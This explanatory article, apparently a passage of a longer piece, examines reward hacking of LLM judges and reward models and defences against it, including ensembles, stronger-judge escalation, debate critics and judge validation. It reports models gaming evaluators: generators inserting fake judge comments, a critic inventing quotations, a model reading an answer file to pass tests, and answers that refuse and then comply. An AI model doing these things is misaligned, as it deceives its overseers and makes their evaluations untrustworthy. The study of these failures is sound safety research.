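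Wang tested both generators on new problems after 50 training steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. With random sampling, accuracy had risen by 13 percentage points for the smaller generator and 23 for the larger. When the generators always chose the most probable token, accuracy had risen by 0.4 and 3.5 points, and these gains could be due to chance. A user could have had most of the benefit without training by switching off random sampling.

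The same sharpening appeared early in the control runs, where the reward depended on whether the answer was actually correct, so sharpening alone is not a sign of hacking. By the end of those runs, only the larger generator had clearly improved without random sampling. The judges therefore caused the larger generator's failure to improve when they supplied the reward. They did not cause the smaller generator's failure to improve, but the weaker judges did cause its decline.

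### How deep and how fast

The next table lists the pairings from the least to the most accurate judge. Accuracy is again how often the judge scores a correct solution above an incorrect one, measured on that generator's solutions before training. The fooled fraction is averaged over steps 101 to 150, and the last column gives the typical step at which that fraction first reached 0.3.

| Judge | Generator | Judge's accuracy | Fooled fraction | Step at which it reached 0.3 |
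|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 67.7% | 0.97 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.80 | 34 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 70.2% | 0.98 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 74.0% | 0.98 | 14 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.5B | 75.9% | 0.99 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.5B | 76.2% | 0.83 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 80.8% | 0.65 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.5B | 82.9% | 0.85 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 84.2% | 0.67 | 23 |
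| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 84.4% | 0.82 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 87.3% | 0.41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 88.5% | 0.37 | 49 |

More accurate judges generally had lower fooled fractions, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower fooled fraction. Hacking also tended to start later with more accurate judges, but the interval for that correlation included zero.

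Wang measured the capability gap by subtracting the generator's accuracy at solving from the judge's accuracy at judging, with both expressed as log-odds. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller generator, these were ln(0.844 ÷ 0.156) = 1.69 and ln(0.33 ÷ 0.67) = −0.71, which gives a gap of 2.40. The gap had no clear correlation with the depth or speed of hacking.

Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance provide the most direct evidence against the gap account. The first was between the pairing just described and a pairing of the larger generator with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, where the gap was only 1.49. Under the gap account, the pairing with the larger gap should have resisted reward hacking longer, but its fooled fraction reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner and ended 0.40 higher.

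The second comparison was between the smaller generator with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, which had a gap of 1.76, and the larger generator with the 3-billion-parameter one, which had a gap of 0.99. The pairing with the larger gap was again hacked sooner, at step 14 instead of 23, and more deeply, by 0.32. In both comparisons, the more accurate judge was hacked later.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

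For any one generator, ranking the judges by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between their accuracy and the generator's, because the generator's accuracy is constant. Only comparisons between the two generators can show whether accuracy or the gap better predicts hacking. With 12 pairings that share judges and generators, Wang could not show statistically that accuracy is the better predictor.

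Accuracy also doesn't fully explain the fooled fractions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge were almost equally accurate on the smaller generator's solutions, but their fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.82. Wang screened other measurements that a developer could make before training and tried the most promising one on three new judges. It ranked them less well than accuracy, which ranked all three correctly, though a random ordering would do so one time in six.

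Only the Qwen3 judge was smaller than its generator. The generator hacked this judge about as fast and as deeply as it hacked a judge of its own size. This result does not support the gap account, but it is a weak test because the small judge was nearly as good at the problems as the generator, and its fooled fraction was so close to 1 that a larger gap could hardly have raised it.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Wang. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Wang set written plans before each stage, reported departures from them and checked the results. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with larger models or another kind of task. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang limits the finding about accuracy to judges with no special training, because Huang and colleagues found that generators still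 hacked mathematics verifiers that were more accurate, especially fine-tuned ones.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The capability gap may matter because it lowers the judge's accuracy. Wang paired four judges with both generators, and all four were less accurate on the larger generator's solutions. The Llama 3.2 judge's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.7%. This fits the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that errors are harder to detect in text from strong generators. A judge's accuracy on a generator's own text therefore already includes part of the effect of the gap.

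That could reconcile Wang's results with those of Kenton and colleagues. Most of Wang's judges were better at mathematics than their generators and probably remained so, since the generators did not improve. Kenton and colleagues' generator was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better. In that situation, a judge's accuracy at the start of training is a poor guide to its later accuracy, because it may be unable to detect the generator's later mistakes.

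Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a gap in size between generator and evaluator has little effect by itself. They used one reward model with only 12 million parameters to train two generators, which were 100 and 500 times as large, and true quality peaked at nearly the same KL for both. But both generators came from the same model family and had similar training, and the larger one may not have been much better at producing texts that the reward model would overrate.

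A direct test would compare generators of very different ability, each paired with a weaker judge, with all the judges equally accurate on their own generator's text at the start. If the more capable generator still hacked its judge faster, the gap in ability between generator and judge would have an effect separate from the judge's initial accuracy. Neither Wang nor Kenton and colleagues ran that comparison.

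The task may also matter, because training does not always increase the harm an evaluator overlooks. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to avoid harmful answers, using a commercial safety judge's probability as the reward. In all 11 runs, training reduced the share of answers that the safety judge confidently passed but the main reference judge rated harmful. These answers usually became a larger share of the remaining harmful answers, because the harmful answers the safety judge could detect fell even faster. For example, if harmful answers fell from 40% to 5% of all answers while the share of them that the judge missed rose from 10% to 40%, missed harmful answers would still fall from 4% to 2% of all answers.

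A plausible reason for the difference is that a chat model can already decline a harmful request, which removes the harm whether or not the judge would have detected it. Wang's generators had no equally easy way to correct a wrong solution.

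## Defences against reward hacking and checks on the result

The simplest defence against reward hacking is to stop training before the generator has learned to exploit many of the evaluator's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Neither method requires extra compute, but with either one the generator misses some real improvement.

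Stopping too early usually sacrifices less quality than stopping too late. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at a certain distance from the starting generator, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. At k times that distance, the improvement is k(1 − ln k) of its peak, whatever the formula's constants are. This is 85% at half the distance, 61% at twice the distance, and zero at about 2.7 times the distance.

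A developer still has to find out roughly where the peak is. The evaluator's own score can't show this, because it keeps rising.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can correct a reward model's errors by having people label the texts that exploit them. Suppose a developer collects 60,000 comparisons between two summaries, and one summary in 1,000 contains an invented detail. Only about 120 comparisons will pair a summary that has an invented detail with one that doesn't, which may be too few for the reward model to learn from. If training then makes the generator put invented details in half of its summaries, 240 new comparisons will include about 120 such pairs.

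Retraining the reward model can correct a mistake the developer didn't anticipate, but only if the labellers notice it. Each round requires new labels, and rushing can make them less reliable, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Repeated retraining made the verifiers in prover-verifier games harder to fool, but those verifiers' labels came from known answers.

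### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes, so a developer can train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine them: using the mean score, using the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from the mean.

In this hypothetical example, five reward models score two summaries of the beach post. One summary is accurate, and the other includes a made-up home town for the man. Only one reward model penalises the made-up detail.

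| | Accurate summary | Summary with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the five models | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | −1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The mean still rewards the invention, while the other two rules favour the accurate summary. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the text, but it also means that a good summary gets a low score if a single model underrates it.

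Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

combined score = −β ln(average of e^(−score ÷ β))

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. In the example, the summary with the invention gets 0.43 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule.

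Scores from a handful of models may be far from normally distributed. With β at 0.1, the variance rule would give the invention −7.6, far below all five models' scores. A variance estimate from five models also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, still recommend the variance rule for small groups of reward models, because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a few scores.

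*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested groups of reward models in both reinforcement learning and selection among drafts. The groups reduced over-optimisation, and they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, from different random starting points, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made some of the same mistakes. If all five models in the example gave the invention a score of 2, every rule would reward it. Averaging over several listeners has the same limitation.

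Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that this is true even when the models differ only in small sets of added parameters and looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

### Asking a stronger judge about uncertain cases

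A developer who can't afford to have a strong judge score every text can use it only where the reward model is least reliable. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving its verdict.

One reward model reads two responses together and estimates how much better one is than the other. It was designed this way because an ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero. Two ordinary models can rank every summary of a post identically while one scores them all three points lower. Taking the lower of the two scores would then ignore the higher-scoring model entirely.

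The reward model also outputs an uncertainty figure, which is higher for pairs that are less like those in its training data. The figure is meant to exclude uncertainty caused by disagreement between people, which a stronger judge can do little to reduce. When the figure exceeds a threshold, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1.

The team tested this on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to catch reward models that respond to style instead of content. The table shows how often the combined system picked the better response.

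| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. With 44% of pairs sent to the judge, the test took 3,007 seconds when the system chose them by uncertainty and 2,615 seconds when it chose them at random. Judging every pair took 5,642 seconds.

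The effect on a generator was much smaller. Training with the reward model alone raised the generator's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for about as many random pairs. Xu and colleagues did not train a generator with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it isn't clear how much of the judge's full benefit comes from using it only on uncertain pairs. They also reported results only for finished generators, which don't show whether the method delays reward hacking in a longer run.

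A system that sends only low-confidence answers to a stronger judge can't correct mistakes that the first judge makes confidently. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee and colleagues found that their commercial safety judge passed 30 of 267 harmful answers with at least 93% confidence. A 93% threshold would have sent about 19% of answers to a stronger judge, but none of those 30. Raising the threshold to 99% cut the confident mistakes from 11.2% of harmful answers to 1.9%, but it meant sending 63% of all answers to the stronger judge.

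The second judge can introduce errors. When Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model with GPT-4o mini judging the uncertain answers, safety did not clearly improve. But the generator refused 50% and 39% of borderline requests in two runs, compared with 26% and 16% without the second judge. People checked a sample of GPT-4o mini's judgements and found that it had marked as harmful 58% of the harmless answers it was sent.

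Yes-or-no verdicts may be part of the problem. When the team kept the original safety judge but rounded its probabilities to 0 or 1, the share of answers that were harmful but confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, whereas it fell with the unrounded probabilities. With rounding, all the answers in 92% of the sampled groups received the same reward, compared with 70–75% without rounding. The generator can learn nothing from such groups.

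### Adding a critic

Another way to help a judge is to show it an argument against each text. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a critic alongside the generator. The generator solves a competition mathematics problem, the critic reads the solution and argues against it, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. This is a form of debate, which other researchers proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

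One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the generator and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The team used the right answers only to monitor training, not to set rewards.

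The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the generator soon overtook it. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

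The team tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. For example, if 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 6 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, approval rises from 69% to 92% but the coefficient falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

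With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. A generator trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 = 45%

The two-point difference comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

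Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. The team could identify the best version of the generator trained without a critic only because it had the right answers. A developer training a summariser has no such answers and might keep a version from well after the peak. With the critic, accuracy levelled off near its highest value, so almost any later version would have been a reasonable choice.

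Some of this stability may have come from slower training. For debate, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. A generator that learns more slowly might take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, and the team did not test slower training without a critic.

### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic can exploit a judge too. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's arguments grew long and won nearly every debate because the judge was biased towards longer text. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post. The team fixed this by limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words and deducting reward when it went over. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

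Even with the limit, the critic was not very honest. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, so it later rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded rejection in capital letters. The reward also overrode the generator's instructions, and the generator learned to solve the problems correctly even when told to give wrong answers.

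Kenton and colleagues mostly accept the critic's dishonesty because they discard the critic after training and use only the generator's first answer. They care about whether the critic's arguments make the generator's rewards more accurate.

The team then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning in private and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which made reward hacking faster. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, but the critic also invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the original judge had achieved with a critic and no reply.

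A reply brought no benefit with the original judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found no benefit from replies in tests where the critic could agree with the solution. Replies may therefore be worth adding only when the judge is very weak or the critic is likely to mislead it.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by another group, in which debate training raised the generator's accuracy but made judge hacking worse. The critic in that experiment learned to win with baseless criticisms. The problems were easier than those Kenton and colleagues used, the starting model could already solve most of them, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

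The generator's accuracy can improve while the judge's gets worse, because the generator learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge initially accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. A harsh critic then lowers those rates to 40% and 5%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 74% to about 57%. But its acceptance rate is still 35 points higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, so training favours correct solutions nearly as strongly as before.

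Kenton and colleagues found that simpler changes did not work. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to grade one at a time, because the judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness. Asking the generator to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Using a critic that did not train alongside the generator worked no better than using no critic.

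The experiment did not apply debate to summaries. If a summary said the couple would drive to the beach when the post said they would cycle, a critic could point out the error and the judge could check the post. No fact can settle whether the man's nerves deserve a mention, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such questions.

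### Separating quality from approval

A defence may reduce reward hacking without preventing it, so the developer still has to check whether the generator's writing has improved. Testing the generator on new prompts isn't enough if the evaluator used in training also scores the results. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, gains in reward carried over to new problems more fully when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on correct answers. They attribute this to a judge's tendency to make the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A trick that earns undeserved reward from the judge on the training prompts will therefore probably earn it on new ones.

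A separate evaluator can expose such tricks if the developer keeps its scores out of the reward. Lee and colleagues used two of these evaluators as reference judges, which sometimes disagreed. In one run, an openly available safety classifier supplied the reward, and the judges' ratings were used to measure how often it confidently passed harmful answers. The rate did not change under the main judge's ratings, but it roughly doubled under the other's, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers to harmful prompts. Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for.

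Length needs a separate check, and one method is to estimate how strongly extra length affects people's or judges' choices and then predict the win rate for texts of equal length. Suppose a generator's summaries beat the starting generator's 70% of the time, so the log-odds of winning are ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30), or 0.85. If each extra 10 tokens adds 0.2 to the log-odds and the new summaries are 15 tokens longer on average, subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.55, a win rate of about 63%. In Xu and colleagues' best run, correcting for length cut the improvement over the starting generator on another test, AlpacaEval, from 5.3 percentage points to 4.1. Length corrections can't detect other habits that please a judge, such as a confident tone.

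People should also read a sample. If 200 comparisons give a win rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a sample of that size can detect a collapse in quality but not a small gain. Narrowing the margin to three points takes about 1,000 comparisons. Choosing texts on which the automated evaluators disagree makes a small sample more useful. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers, many of which one evaluator had passed and another had flagged. People judged only 13% of those disputed answers harmful, so the reference judge had greatly overestimated how much harm was going undetected. But the sample was small, and the two labellers often disagreed.

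### Validating the judge

A judge that agrees with people on the examples used to adjust its instructions may not agree with them elsewhere. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes tuning a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of a small subset, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54 code repositories. If the subset contained 15 repositories, the judge matched 12 of those and just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (The paper gives the size of the subset as 15 in one place and 10 in another.)

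Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers rated 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the other 39, so some of the mismatches could be that model's mistakes. The paper is also one engineer's report on his own systems, not a controlled experiment.

Wahi gives an example of a judge's approval rising without any improvement in quality. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a model that reviewed contracts and kept the changes that increased the judge's approval. The judge was more likely to pass explanations containing certain keywords, so the program began requiring those keywords in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding problems in contracts.

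Developers can reserve some test cases before they begin and never use the details of failures on them to guide changes. In Wahi's largest test, instructions tuned on 81 cases raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on those cases and by 10.5 on 19 reserved ones. The gain on the reserved cases is encouraging, but it amounts to only two more passes.

Another precaution is to include a test case that a system can pass only by cheating. One of Wahi's 47 test cases accidentally required the model to report a full stop as a serious contract violation. Some runs passed all 47, which revealed that the model had found a file containing the answers. Without access to the file, it passed 68.1% of the cases.

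Researchers also need to recheck a judge whenever its developer updates it. Lee and colleagues re-marked 4,324 stored examples with a new version of their safety judge for $0.14. The new version agreed with the old one on at least 98% of items in every dataset. It missed 29 harmful answers with high confidence, compared with 30 for the old version.

### When independent checks fail

Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues' judge confidently passed 30 harmful answers, and Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, also missed 15 of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have shared about three. Stronger models did little better on the hardest cases. During training, the safety judge confidently passed ten sampled answers that people labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one.

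Judges may also favour text from particular models. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. Preference leakage is a similar bias towards a generator trained on text from the judge or a closely related model. Either bias would raise the generator's test score without making its writing better for people.

To measure such a bias, a developer can have people and the judge compare the same pairs. If the judge prefers the related generator's text 65% of the time and people prefer it 50% of the time, the judge is biased by 15 percentage points, although some of that may come from a preference for length or style. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment used models from a single family and did not include this check.

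People also make mistakes as checkers. Kenton and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) as showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed text. OpenAI's contractors made more mistakes when judging solutions from a highly trained generator, even though that generator had never been trained on human approval.

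Suppose half of a generator's summaries are accurate both before and after training. At first, readers approve 85% of the accurate summaries and 35% of the inaccurate ones, or 60% overall. After training, they approve 90% and 60%, so overall approval rises 15 points to 75%, although accuracy hasn't changed.

To detect whether training has made the generator more misleading, the developer needs some summaries whose errors are already known, perhaps because experts have checked each claim against the source. The developer can then compare how many of those errors ordinary readers miss before and after training. The readers also need the source text and enough time to use it, or they may rate how plausible a summary sounds instead.

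### Choosing a version from a training log

The following log is invented. A developer trains a summariser on forum posts, using a language model judge that rates each summary from 1 to 10. An independent judge and a group of people compare the new summaries with those from the starting generator, which average 30 tokens. Each human figure comes from 200 comparisons. The equal-length column uses the same adjustment as before, 0.2 in log-odds for every 10 extra tokens.

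| Training step | Training judge's rating | Win rate, independent judge | Win rate, people | People's win rate at equal length | Average tokens | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.4 | 58% | 57% | 56% | 33 | 3 |
| 500 | 7.0 | 65% | 64% | 61% | 36 | 8 |
| 750 | 7.5 | 67% | 62% | 56% | 42 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 66% | 51% | 43% | 47 | 34 |

Going by the training judge's ratings alone, the developer would keep step 1,000. But people no longer prefer that version to the starting generator, and they would probably like it less if the summaries were of equal length. The independent judge's ratings barely reflect the decline, so it may share a weakness with the training judge. The developer should read the summaries from step 1,000 that both judges rated highly and people rejected. If many of them contain plausible but made-up details, those pairs would be useful for retraining a reward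 model or rewriting the judge's instructions.

The choice between steps 500 and 750 is less certain. Step 750 scores slightly higher with the independent judge and step 500 slightly higher with people, but the human figures have a margin of error of about seven points. Step 500 is the better choice because its summaries are shorter, its estimated win rate at equal length is higher, and it differs less from the starting generator. If the true peak is a little later, stopping at step 500 loses only a small part of the improvement.

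The developer should then test the version from step 500 on new posts with new readers, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. If all four versions were equally good, the highest of four win rates from samples of 200 would overstate the true rate by about 3.5 points on average. If the new sample gives a win rate near 60%, the developer can keep this version and train it further with a corrected evaluator.
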